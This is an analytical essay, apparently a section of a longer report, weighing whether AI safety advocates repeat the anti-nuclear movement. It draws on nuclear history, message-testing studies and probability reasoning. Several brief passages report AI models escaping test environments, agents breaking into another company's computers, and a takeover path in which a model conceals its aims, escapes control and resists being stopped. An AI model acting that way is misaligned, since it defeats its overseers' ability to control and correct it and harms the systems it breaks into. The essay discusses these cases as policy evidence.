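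### Which claims of harm hold up

Good evidence supports the premise that people exaggerated the dangers of accidents and radiation. Jarvis and colleagues cite psychological research in which the average person greatly overestimated both the probability of a nuclear accident and the deaths it would cause. It is less clear that informed critics exaggerated the dangers of proliferation or lax regulation.

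The evidence that nuclear power's decline did harm is strongest for countries that closed working reactors while they still burned coal. Germany's decision to do so very probably caused thousands of deaths, and fear after Fukushima clearly hastened that decision. The evidence that Japan's shutdowns did harm is credible, but the estimated national total is weakly supported. The decline probably did harm in the United States too, but any estimate of how much depends on a guess about how many reactors fear prevented.

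Claims that anti-nuclear fear killed millions of people, such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng's, are inflated on present evidence. If coal power causes 25 deaths per TWh, it would have had to replace 80,000 TWh of lost nuclear electricity to kill two million people. That is more than all the world's reactors generated from 1971 to 2009. A smaller loss would be enough in a country with very dirty coal plants, such as China, for which Kharecha and Hansen use a rate of 77 deaths per TWh. But China built few reactors before 2000 for reasons that had little to do with public protest.

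## Whether AI safety advocates repeat the anti-nuclear movement

Exaggerated fear of nuclear power probably caused deaths, though fewer than critics of the anti-nuclear movement often claim. Opponents of AI restrictions say that safety advocates are doing to AI what anti-nuclear campaigners did to reactors. By late 2026, however, fear of an AI catastrophe had restricted the technology very little, so the accusation is mostly a prediction. The accusation is more accurate for people who block data centres and for campaigners who choose their arguments by testing what alarms the public.

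### The accusation as critics make it

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this comparison in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He blames the loss of nuclear power on "bad ideas" that "effectively outlawed fission". One of these is the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should act against a serious danger before they are certain of it. Andreessen says its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power.

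The AI researcher Andrew Ng is more careful about motives in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026). He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organizations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI, and to the lobbyists, politicians and companies that spread those messages. He wants Congress to override state laws that limit AI development, because he thinks one bad state law could stifle AI across the country. In an earlier letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he accused companies that train large models of pushing for rules that burden their competitors.

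Ng also says that oil companies "worked for years to create fear of nuclear energy". He offers no evidence, and the history is mixed. The oil executive Robert O. Anderson helped pay for the founding of Friends of the Earth, which opposed nuclear power. But Exxon ran a business making reactor fuel in the 1970s, and Gulf Oil part-owned a company that designed reactors.

James Pethokoukis wrote in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word of the manifesto he disagreed with. He mainly accuses environmental groups. In *The axis of US decline* he suspects that some activists see data centres as a new way to attack the revival of nuclear power. Microsoft's need for electricity, for example, is bringing an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island back into service. He quotes the Sierra Club as saying it is "unequivocally opposed to nuclear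 energy". But he notes that the group did not join the roughly 200 environmental groups that demanded a halt to new data centres, so even his main example has not taken up all three causes.

The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday's nuclear power opposition* (2026) adds alleged Chinese interference to the comparison. It says that the social network X uncovered about 200,000 fake Chinese accounts, of which 200 (0.1%) were assigned to slow American AI. The column also repeats a claim that regulation made nuclear power nine times as expensive, which goes far beyond the evidence on why reactor costs rose. It mainly argues against a proposed federal moratorium on data centres and barely addresses whether advanced AI could escape human control.

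### Where the precautionary principle came from

Andreessen is wrong about the origin of the precautionary principle. West German officials developed it in the early 1970s under the name *Vorsorgeprinzip*, mainly to deal with air pollution. It spread through agreements on the North Sea in the 1980s, and governments endorsed a version of it in the Rio Declaration of 1992. American utilities placed their last reactor orders of that era in 1978, before most American officials had heard of the principle.

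Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959 required anyone building a reactor to take precautions against damage, but it also aimed to promote nuclear power. In a 1978 case about a reactor at Kalkar, West Germany's constitutional court ruled that lawmakers did not have to exclude every conceivable risk and that citizens had to accept the small risk that remained.

More charitably, Andreessen may be using "the precautionary principle" as a name for an attitude, a readiness to stop things because they might be dangerous. Campaigners against reactors had that attitude. But Quiggin (2023), an economist replying to Andreessen's manifesto, points out that many sensible people have endorsed the principle, and they were not all endorsing the same thing. The Rio version only rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible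 damage. A much stronger version requires developers to prove that a technology is safe before they use it.

Andreessen complains that the precautionary principle would have prevented virtually all progress since humans first used fire. This is a fair objection to the strong version, which requires proof of safety in advance, because nobody could have proved fire safe. It doesn't apply to the Rio Declaration's version, which calls only for cost-effective precautions. Safety advocates who want developers to report incidents need only the Rio version. Others want no larger models until somebody proves them safe, which requires something close to the strong version.

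### The study Ng cites

Ng's letter draws on a study that he found through the newsletter AI Panic but does not name. It is almost certainly *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, a title that appears in *AI PANIC*, Reletter's list of the newsletter's recent issues. Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran the trial.

The group's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could "use immediately". It described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. The group planned to show different people different harms, then measure what they said they would do and whether they took a real step, such as signing a petition. It also proposed to study earlier movements against nuclear power and genetically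 modified crops for lessons that AI campaigners could apply.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports the results. Social Change Lab registered its design in advance and randomly assigned 3,467 British adults. After people had read about a harm, the researchers scored how willing they were to act on it:

| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
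|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These scores seem to be relative, with the most mobilizing harm set at 100, so extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on it. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated intention, though signing a petition at the end of a survey takes very little effort.

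Ng correctly reports the trial's findings on extinction and the environment. He adds that AI-enabled warfare also works well as a message, but the forum post gives no score for it. His remark that harm to children motivates people fits another study better because, according to the forum post, the British trial did not test that harm separately.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger that resembles nothing in their lives. In 1983, by contrast, a film about nuclear war could draw on memories of Hiroshima and bombed European cities.

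Trippenbach and colleagues give safety advocates awkward political advice. They believe that existential risk is real, but they recommend campaigning on nearer harms to create public demand for rules that would also reduce that risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes later focus groups, held in July and August 2026, in which the most effective argument for safety rules similarly began with jobs, data centres and children, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and mentioned catastrophe last.

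A campaigner who fears extinction but talks about children is not lying if what they say about children is true. Ng's suspicion gains more support from a passage in which Trippenbach and colleagues discuss the *availability heuristic*, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They say that news of a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot leads people to think such cases are more common than they may be, and then call such stories useful for making AI a political issue "regardless of how common they may be". Somebody who follows that advice knowingly benefits from an exaggerated impression, even if every story is accurate.

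Ng still overstates the case when he refers to an "anti-AI coalition." Trippenbach and colleagues published their reasoning openly, and the forum post's writer, a technology founder, says he is not protesting against AI. Testing messages is ordinary political practice. The results also weaken the anti-nuclear accusation, because the fear that safety advocates care about most turned out to be the least likely to move the public.

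### Whether safety advocates exaggerate

Engineers could estimate an upper limit on the harm from a reactor accident. The fuel in a power station contains too little fissile uranium to explode like an atomic bomb, so the worst possible accident is a release of radioactive material. Engineers know roughly how much of this material a reactor core holds, and they can estimate how much might escape, how many people live downwind and how many cancers a given dose would cause. The Atomic Energy Commission's unpublished estimate of 45,000 deaths came from a calculation of this kind. People could dispute each number in the calculation, but no plausible estimate reached human extinction.

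Critics can show that some nuclear campaigners exaggerated by comparing their figures with better ones, but there is no agreed figure for the risk from advanced AI against which to measure exaggeration. Unlike a reactor, an AI model has no fixed stock of dangerous material, and the harm it could do depends on its abilities, what people connect it to and how well they respond when it goes wrong. Experts also disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe.

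Opponents of restriction answer that if no one can state the maximum harm, no evidence can refute the fear, and people could ban any new technology by imagining something bad enough. Weiss-Blatt's AI Panic quotes a critic who describes the speakers in a recent documentary as so practised that they have "stopped noticing they have no evidence". *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the fear to films made after 1945, such as *Godzilla* and *Dr. Strangelove*, which taught audiences that uncontrolled science threatens humanity.

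The history of films doesn't show whether the safety advocates are right, because a belief can have a silly origin and still be true. Films may not even help them. Trippenbach and colleagues think Hollywood has hurt the advocates by making an AI takeover seem like something from a superhero story.

The complaint that the argument for danger cannot be refuted is partly right. Not knowing the upper limit is no evidence that the danger is large, and a campaigner who treats it as evidence could never be satisfied. But researchers can test parts of the argument. To take control from people, a model would have to pursue aims its developers did not intend, conceal this, escape their control and then withstand efforts to stop it. The 2026 break-ins showed that models can already escape a test environment, though people then stopped them. If much more capable models repeatedly failed to do any of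 these things in well-designed tests, advocates ought to lower their estimates of the danger. They should say in advance which results would persuade them, just as people who ask for more evidence before regulating should say what evidence they want.

The lack of a disaster so far tests only the most confident forecasts. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly over the period, implies about a 97% chance (0.9^0.3) of getting through the first three years, so three quiet years are almost no evidence against it. A forecast of 90% implies only about a 50% chance (0.1^0.3), so quiet years count against it quite quickly.

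Claims about nearer harms are easier to check. Ng argues that the public greatly overestimates the environmental harm of data centres, and that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but he gives no figures for either claim. Pethokoukis calls people's worries about electricity and water mostly unfounded, but in the same article he cites a JPMorgan report in which data centres' share of American electricity rises from 4.4% in 2023 to as much as 12% in 2028. That increase makes it reasonable to ask whether people's bills will rise, though it doesn't show that they will.

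### What had restricted AI by late 2026

The anti-nuclear accusation also requires that fear produce restrictions and that these block the technology. Several things had limited AI by October 2026, but few of them resulted from warnings about extinction:

| Restriction | Position in late 2026 | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force; developers must disclose their safety practices | Concern about catastrophic risk |
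| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Concern about catastrophic risk |
| California's SB 243, on companion chatbots | In force | Harm to children |
| European Union's AI Act | Partly in force; the main duties for high-risk uses postponed | Product safety and fundamental rights |
| Local opposition to data centres | Has blocked or delayed many projects | Power, water, noise and land |
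| Developers' own pauses | Some training stopped; one release shelved | The developers' own models breaking rules |

The European Union has been loosening its AI law. The National Law Review reported that amendments in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028. In his letter, Ng welcomed a White House proposal to override state laws on AI development.

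The developers' pauses were real but partial. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a release planned for October. Both decisions came after its own systems had misbehaved. A campaign may have made executives more cautious, but pausing in response to a fault, as an airline does when it grounds defective planes, is different from giving in to public panic.

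Meanwhile the industry kept growing and its models kept improving. Pethokoukis cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet will spend a combined $5.3 trillion on buildings and equipment from 2025 to 2030. METR times tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate was about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for a model that Anthropic was testing in March 2026. METR warns that its tasks are too short to measure the newest models reliably, but neither the spending forecast nor the test results suggest that public fear has stopped AI development.

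Data centres are the exception. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts more than 800 community groups opposing them in 49 American states. Local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. These sums are large even beside $5.3 trillion, but they overstate the loss because a project delayed by six months is counted in full and developers can often build elsewhere.

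Data centres also resemble reactors more than AI models do, so if anything in AI repeats the history of American reactors, it will probably be data centre construction. A data centre needs a fixed site, local permits, a grid connection and a great deal of borrowed money. Opponents can challenge it locally, and each month of delay costs the owner interest while the chips lose value. A company can train a model in one state and sell it in another, but it can't easily move a half-finished building.

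The boom in AI investment doesn't disprove the prediction, since American reactor orders collapsed soon after their record year. But those orders ended mainly because demand slowed and credit was expensive, so the precedent gives AI investors at least as much reason to watch their customers and lenders as to watch protesters.

### Who the advocates are and what they want

The accusation that AI safety advocates repeat the anti-nuclear movement groups together people who want different things. Some want audits and disclosure while development continues, and others want to slow it down. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Pause AI wants training of larger systems to stop until people can do it safely. ControlAI's *Sign our open statement*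 calls for binding rules "to prevent the development of dangerous AI models" and reports that over 200,000 people have signed.

The anti-nuclear movement contained similar divisions:

| Aim | AI example | Nearest nuclear example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and disclose | Advocates of audits and incident reports | The Union of Concerned Scientists, when it sought stricter cooling rules |
| Slow down or stop until conditions are met | Pause AI | California's 1976 bar on new reactor sites until waste disposal was solved |
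| Prevent development | ControlAI, for models it considers dangerous | The Clamshell Alliance at Seabrook |
| Stop a local project | Opponents of a particular data centre | Suffolk County at Shoreham |

Requests for audits are weak evidence that AI safety advocates are repeating the anti-nuclear movement, since an inspection need not stop anything. Inspections can become a barrier if inspectors keep changing the requirements, as regulators did with reactors under construction, but no AI law yet gives inspectors that power. A conditional pause deserves more suspicion because its condition may never be met. California's condition for new reactor sites is still unmet after half a century, and a pause until AI is "safe" could last as long if nobody defines "safe" or decides who judges it.

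The two movements also differ in membership. Some nuclear industry insiders joined the campaign against nuclear power, including three General Electric engineers who resigned in 1976. But the signatories of the July 2026 letter included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and nobody of that rank in the reactor business asked the government to help slow it down. Ng would say that large companies have an interest in rules that burden their competitors. That could explain some executives' support, but it is a weaker explanation of why a thousand employees, many of them shareholders in their companies, would ask for slower growth.

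The AI safety movement has drawn far fewer people than the anti-nuclear movement did. Pause AI's largest protest up to February 2026 drew about 300 people in London, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Police arrested more than 1,400 people at Seabrook in 1977, and nearly 200,000 attended an anti-nuclear rally in New York in 1979. In the same months as the London march, a petition against a data centre in Pennsylvania collected over 1,800 signatures and ended the project. Waging Nonviolence (2025) attributed the lack of a mass movement to the speed of AI development, saying that most people had barely understood one version of the technology before the next arrived.

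Advocates have relied more on persuading legislators and reaching people online. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 lawmakers on extinction risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where safety groups taught video creators who usually cover romance novels or climate change how to warn their viewers about rogue AI. Critics see this as an organized publicity campaign, and they are right, though opponents of regulation also pay for publicity.

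Some AI safety advocates study the movements they are accused of repeating. *Go Mobilize*, written for people who want a pause in AI development, treats the campaign against GM crops as encouraging because it brought about an effective moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s. Most scientists consider the approved GM crops as safe as ordinary ones, so those campaigners succeeded even though they were largely mistaken about the danger. AI campaigners who copy their tactics aren't necessarily mistaken too, but the success of a campaign for a pause would not be evidence that the pause was needed.

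Other advocates look to treaties. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose supporters include Nobel laureates and former heads of state, cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor example of hostility to nuclear power because it restricts weapons but recognizes its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy.

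Opponents of data centres mostly have other concerns. Greenpeace criticizes Nvidia because the factories that make its chips burn fossil fuels, and asks it to switch to wind and solar power. A company could grant these requests and still build a system that nobody can control, or halt all frontier research and go on running data centres for existing models. The two groups may nevertheless cooperate. The technology founder on the forum advised safety advocates that they don't need "epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones". If they follow this advice, they will share responsibility for restrictions that their allies win with bad arguments.

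### Advocates who support nuclear power

Several prominent people who have warned about AI support nuclear power, which suggests that fear of AI is not simply the old hostility to technology. Bill Gates signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He also founded TerraPower, a reactor company that received a permit in March 2026 to build in Wyoming. Elon Musk urged Europe in 2022 to restart its idle nuclear power stations, and a year later he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models.

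Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* in 2023, a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has been overwhelmingly good and that delaying it usually does great harm. But he considers AI fundamentally different because it could produce a new kind of mind that surpasses people and might displace them.

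These examples show that a person can consistently support most technology and fear AI, but not how common that combination is. Gates and Musk are also odd representatives of a protest movement, and Musk went on to build frontier AI. A survey of Pause AI members' views on nuclear reactors would be more informative. Claiming that AI is an exception also doesn't make it one, and anti-nuclear campaigners had plausible reasons to think nuclear technology was an exception too.

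### Whether slowing AI costs lives

Andreessen lists deaths that AI could prevent, including those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and concludes that anyone who slows AI down is responsible for them. He applies this to "any" slowdown, which would include a developer's decision to stop a test after its AI agents have broken into another company's computers.

If AI's benefits grow for years and then level off at V lives saved a year, delaying the start by D years eventually loses about D × V lives, because each stage of that growth arrives D years later. A one-year delay would therefore eventually lose about V lives, even if AI would have saved hardly anyone in its first year.

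Suppose, purely for illustration, that mature AI would prevent a million deaths a year, so a one-year delay would lead to about a million deaths. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about one in 8,200, or 0.012 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% would only have to think the delay lowers it to about 9.99%, but for someone who puts it at one in a million, even eliminating the risk would not save enough lives. A delay could also increase the risk if a less careful developer, perhaps in China, used the year to take the lead.

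Andreessen assumes that AI is safe, which avoids the question of whether it would save lives or kill people. If blocking a machine that would save lives is murder, building one that kills people is hardly better. In praise of markets, he also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. But a company that collects so little of the benefit to society would also pay for little of the harm from a disaster, which is a standard argument for regulating it.

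Delaying frontier AI would differ from losing a generation of nuclear reactors because people would have different substitutes. When utilities failed to build a reactor, they often burned coal, which kills people at a known rate. If developers stopped training larger models, doctors and scientists could keep using the existing ones, and specialized systems, such as those that drive cars or predict protein shapes, could continue to improve. Society would lose the discoveries that only more capable general-purpose models could make, and nobody knows how many there would be.

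Substitutes matter for nuclear power as well. Quiggin replies to Andreessen that the world now installs about 400 gigawatts of solar panels a year, almost as much as the total capacity of its nuclear reactors. This comparison overstates solar power's contribution, because panels produce nothing at night and generate only about a fifth as much electricity as reactors of the same capacity. Cheap solar power also came far too late for people who breathed coal smoke in the 1980s. Still, the growth of solar power shows that blocking one technology doesn't end progress in the field.

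The comparison with nuclear power supports critics of AI safety advocates in one respect, which is that a long halt could do lasting damage in either field. Countries that stopped building reactors lost experienced workers and suppliers, and later found it hard to start again. An AI ban lasting decades might do a lot of similar damage, but a short pause would probably do little, since researchers could keep working on existing models.

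### How the premises hold up

Some AI safety advocates exaggerate the danger, but it is unproven that the rest do. People who call extinction nearly certain claim more than anyone knows, and campaigners encourage exaggeration when they emphasize rare tragedies because audiences overestimate them. But nobody has shown that a 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe is too high, whereas researchers could show that many claims about radiation were exaggerated.

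AI safety advocates' fears have contributed only a little to restrictions on AI. Concern about catastrophe contributed to the disclosure laws in California and New York. The fights over data centres have had much larger effects, but most of the people involved are worried about something other than catastrophe.

Restrictions were not blocking AI in late 2026. The prediction that they will is credible for restrictions on data centres and for a pause with no defined end, but weak for audits and disclosure requirements.

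*The loss exceeds the harm avoided.* This premise is probably false of disclosure rules, because so little is lost by adopting them. It could well be true of a long worldwide ban if the danger from AI is small, and the ban could then cause more deaths than anti-nuclear campaigners did. The nuclear precedent is not evidence of how large the danger from AI is.

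## What either precedent can show about AI

If AI developers have hidden a danger, or safety advocates have exaggerated one, that is a reason to trust them less, but it doesn't show how dangerous AI is or whether governments should restrict it. The precedents are also more complicated than the accusations imply. Nuclear officials and manufacturers played down dangers too, and an oil executive helped fund a group that campaigned against reactors.

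### The accident estimate that officials withheld

The Atomic Energy Commission was fairly candid at first. In 1957 it published WASH-740, a study of what could happen if a large reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. It estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage. The commission put the odds at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. According to Time magazine, WASH-740 probably caused more disaffection with nuclear plants than any critic's argument.

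*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the update that Congress's atomic energy committee requested in 1964. The update produced the estimate of 45,000 deaths, which was higher than the first estimate because reactors had become larger and contained more radioactive material. The commission tried to show that such an accident was very unlikely. One contractor could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. Another method implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one accident. The commission's staff judged these estimates useless, and the commission published none of the results.

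WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, calls this a cover-up and says the commission feared more opposition to new reactors. Wellock writes that the update was unpublished but "not secret". The commission may not have hidden that the update existed, since critics and Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska knew enough to ask for it. But it refused them all, and the update became public only through a freedom-of-information request.

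Manufacturers were more dismissive than the commission. In the late 1960s a consultant warned that a reactor's automatic shutdown system might fail when a routine fault made it necessary. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while American, Canadian and British experts put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the commission, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". General Electric's estimate was very poor and suited the company, but it doesn't prove manufactured doubt, because its engineers may have believed the number.

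The commission also came into conflict with John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at the Livermore laboratory, which it funded. In 1969 they calculated that exposing every American to the highest average dose of radiation the government allowed would cause about 16,000 extra cases of cancer a year, and they asked for a limit ten times stricter. The commission disputed their work. Tamplin then lost most of his staff, and Gofman later lost his funding. Both men called this retaliation, which officials denied. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee agreed that the limit was unnecessarily high, though it expected fewer deaths than Gofman and Tamplin did. The commission was right, however, that reactors exposed the public to only a tiny fraction of the limit.

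The nuclear establishment could therefore serve as a precedent for the doubt-merchant accusation. But its conduct didn't make reactors as deadly as the withheld estimate suggested. According to Rasmussen's 1975 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, earlier studies had "deliberately maximized" the consequences of an accident. Rasmussen's study also had serious flaws, and the agency partly rejected it four years later. Even so, nuclear power has proved far less deadly than coal.

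### Robert O. Anderson's gift

Ng claims in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that oil companies created the fear of nuclear energy. If that is right, an industry protecting its sales created the fear that opponents of restriction complain about. The main evidence is a gift from Anderson, who headed the Atlantic Richfield oil company (ARCO), to the conservationist David Brower, who founded Friends of the Earth.

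Adams (2013), in *Robert O. Anderson*, puts the gift at $200,000 in 1970, or about $1.7 million in today's money. Adams is a nuclear advocate and took the figure from a book by F. William Engdahl. RPMA Networks' *Founded for oil money by a nuclear opponent*, which is hostile to Friends of the Earth, puts it at $80,000 in 1969. The earlier date fits a founding gift better, since Friends of the Earth incorporated in May 1969, according to EBSCO's *Brower Forms Friends of the Earth*. Engdahl also claims that Anderson and ARCO's foundation channelled millions of dollars to opponents of nuclear energy, but the passage Adams quotes contains no evidence for this.

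Adams suspects the gift was part of a wider oil-industry strategy. He argues that oil executives meet regularly in private and had a motive to hold back a competitor. He quotes an obituary that says Anderson favoured nuclear power, but replies that a person can easily say so while secretly working against it. If we accept that reply, nothing Anderson said in favour of reactors could count as evidence against the theory.

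Anderson may simply have cared about nature. Chicago Booth's *Robert O. Anderson, AB ’39* describes his "deep concern for the quality of the environment". The gift was also a strange way to protect oil profits. ARCO had discovered a huge oil field in Alaska (*Robert O. Anderson and ARCO*, 2013), and Friends of the Earth, soon after it formed, won an injunction against a plan to bury the pipeline that would carry Alaskan oil (*Friends of the Earth*, Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1994).

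The gift also came too late to have created the fear of reactors. WASH-740 had been public for more than a decade, and Adams acknowledges that Brower had already fought nuclear power at the Sierra Club, his previous organization. So the evidence shows that one oil executive helped an existing opponent of reactors set up a new group, but it doesn't support Ng's claim about oil companies in general. Even if oil companies had paid for the whole movement, that wouldn't have changed how safe reactors were.

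### From one precedent to many

Anyone arguing about AI can choose a precedent that ended the way they expect AI to end. A larger collection of cases helps only if nobody chose them for how they ended. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which Guest cites against AI companies, is the second of two volumes. The agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that the editors of the first volume (2001) asked the contributors of each case study when the first credible warning came and what regulators did or failed to do about it. Every case in the 2001 volume was a missed alarm. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest false alarms but received no suitable examples.

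The 2013 volume tried to fill the gap. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, then checked each against scientific reviews, preferring those by international bodies. A case counted as a false alarm only if it met both of these conditions:

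- A government suspected a risk and took regulatory action against it, which could be as mild as requiring a label.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity didn't pose that risk.

| Result | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No government regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
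| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The 1976 swine flu vaccination |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them shouldn't prevent justified precautions.

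In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the statistician Louis Anthony Cox objected to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He argued that its criteria labelled many highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proof of cause. Some of the classifications support his objection. Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring MSG as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration considers it generally safe.

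Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm also leaves out the most common complaint about regulation, that governments overreact to small but real risks. A rule that costs a fortune to prevent one death could never count as a false alarm, because the risk exists. This omission matters for the anti-nuclear accusation, which requires only that the danger be smaller than campaigners claimed. Hansen and Tickner concede that whether a rule is excessive is "highly subjective".

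They rightly stress the financial reasons for the fall in reactor orders, and add that critics of the anti-nuclear movement overlook nuclear waste and the cost of nuclear electricity. But they also quote the argument that abandoning reactors made the United States depend on fossil fuels, and never answer it. Their comparison can't show whether stopping reactors was a mistake, because it leaves out deaths from coal.

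The count of 4 false alarms is hard to interpret because 32 of the 88 cases are uncertain. If all 32 turned out to be false alarms, the count would rise to 36, or 41%. The cases also aren't a random sample of warnings, since most came from a few authors who were complaining about overregulation. The study is good evidence that people often call warnings false alarms too early, but it can't show how often warnings are wrong. Almost none of its cases resembles a new technology that might cause a worldwide catastrophe.

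Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms are rare partly because regulators work so hard to avoid them. This is plausible, but it undermines their advice. If strict standards of evidence keep false alarms rare, relaxing those standards would probably produce more.

The swine flu case is the closest of the four to the argument about AI. In January 1976 a virus similar to the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, infected soldiers in New Jersey. Experts whom President Gerald Ford consulted voted unanimously for mass vaccination. One government adviser had proposed making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but officials thought distributing it would then take too long. Reports of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, and the pandemic never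 came.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision was still defensible, given what scientists knew. They are probably right about making the vaccine, but two studies had already suggested the virus was mild, which strengthened the case for storing the vaccine. AI policy has similar intermediate options, such as preparing the legal power to pause training without using it yet.

### What conduct counts for

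A precedent can reasonably affect how suspicious an outsider is at the start. After that, the outsider's judgment should depend mostly on evidence about the particular company. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much different kinds of evidence should count.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI developer is hiding a danger it knows of, and the developer then calls for more research. Suppose also that 90% of developers hiding a danger would do this, but so would 80% of those hiding nothing. Of 1,000 such developers, 100 would be hiding a danger, and 90 of these would call for research. Of the other 900, 720 would call for it too. The chance that this developer is hiding a danger is therefore 90 in 810, or about 11%, so its call for research should barely change the outsider's estimate.

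Now suppose that a lawsuit instead produces an internal memo contradicting the developer's public claims. Suppose also that investigators would find such a memo at 50% of developers hiding a danger and at 2% of the others, where it might record one employee's mistake. Out of 1,000 developers, 100 of them hiding a danger, 50 guilty developers and 18 innocent ones would have such a memo, so the chance that this developer is hiding a danger rises from 10% to about 74%.

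The starting point still makes a large difference:

| Chance at the start | After a call for research | After the memo |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 20% |
| 10% | 11% | 74% |
| 50% | 53% | 96% |

Someone who thinks most industries behave like the cigarette makers might start with a 50% chance that a developer is dishonest, but nobody has surveyed enough industries to justify a particular number, and Hansen and Tickner counted disputed warnings rather than dishonest companies. The memo is also weaker evidence if it is ambiguous. If 20% of innocent developers would have an equally damaging memo, perhaps because critics could quote an ordinary disagreement out of context, finding one raises the chance of dishonesty only from 10% to 22%.

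The absence of a known memo is evidence of innocence only if somebody has looked for one. With the original numbers, a thorough search that found nothing would reduce the chance of guilt from 10% to about 5%.

The same reasoning applies to safety advocates. Sincere and insincere campaigners both test which messages persuade people, so message testing is weak evidence of dishonesty. An email in which a campaigner admits to inventing a probability of extinction would be much stronger evidence.

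### Why a liar's claim can still be true

Proof that a company hid a warning doesn't prove that the danger is real, because a memo shows only what its author believed. An engineer could write privately that a model would soon escape human control, and be wrong. The memo might also concern a different danger. A hidden report that a chatbot had encouraged suicides would be grave evidence against its developer, but little evidence that AI could cause human extinction.

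Dishonesty mainly makes a speaker's assurances worthless. Suppose someone puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%, and its developer then says it is safe. An honest developer would say this of 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones, so the assurance lowers the chance to about 3%. If the developer turns out to have been ready to call any model safe, the listener should go back to 20%, but has no reason to conclude that the model is dangerous.

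Companies have more reason to hide alarming test results than reassuring ones, so learning that a company is withholding a result should raise the estimate of danger. The Atomic Energy Commission's critics were right to suspect that the withheld update to WASH-740 predicted worse accident consequences than the original. But the update didn't establish how likely an accident was, and the critics couldn't have inferred that from the commission's refusal to publish it.

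Exposing a dishonest campaigner works the same way. If a safety advocate made up the figure of a 50% chance of extinction, people should discard that number and return to whatever other evidence they have, rather than conclude that the chance is zero.

### How large the danger would have to be

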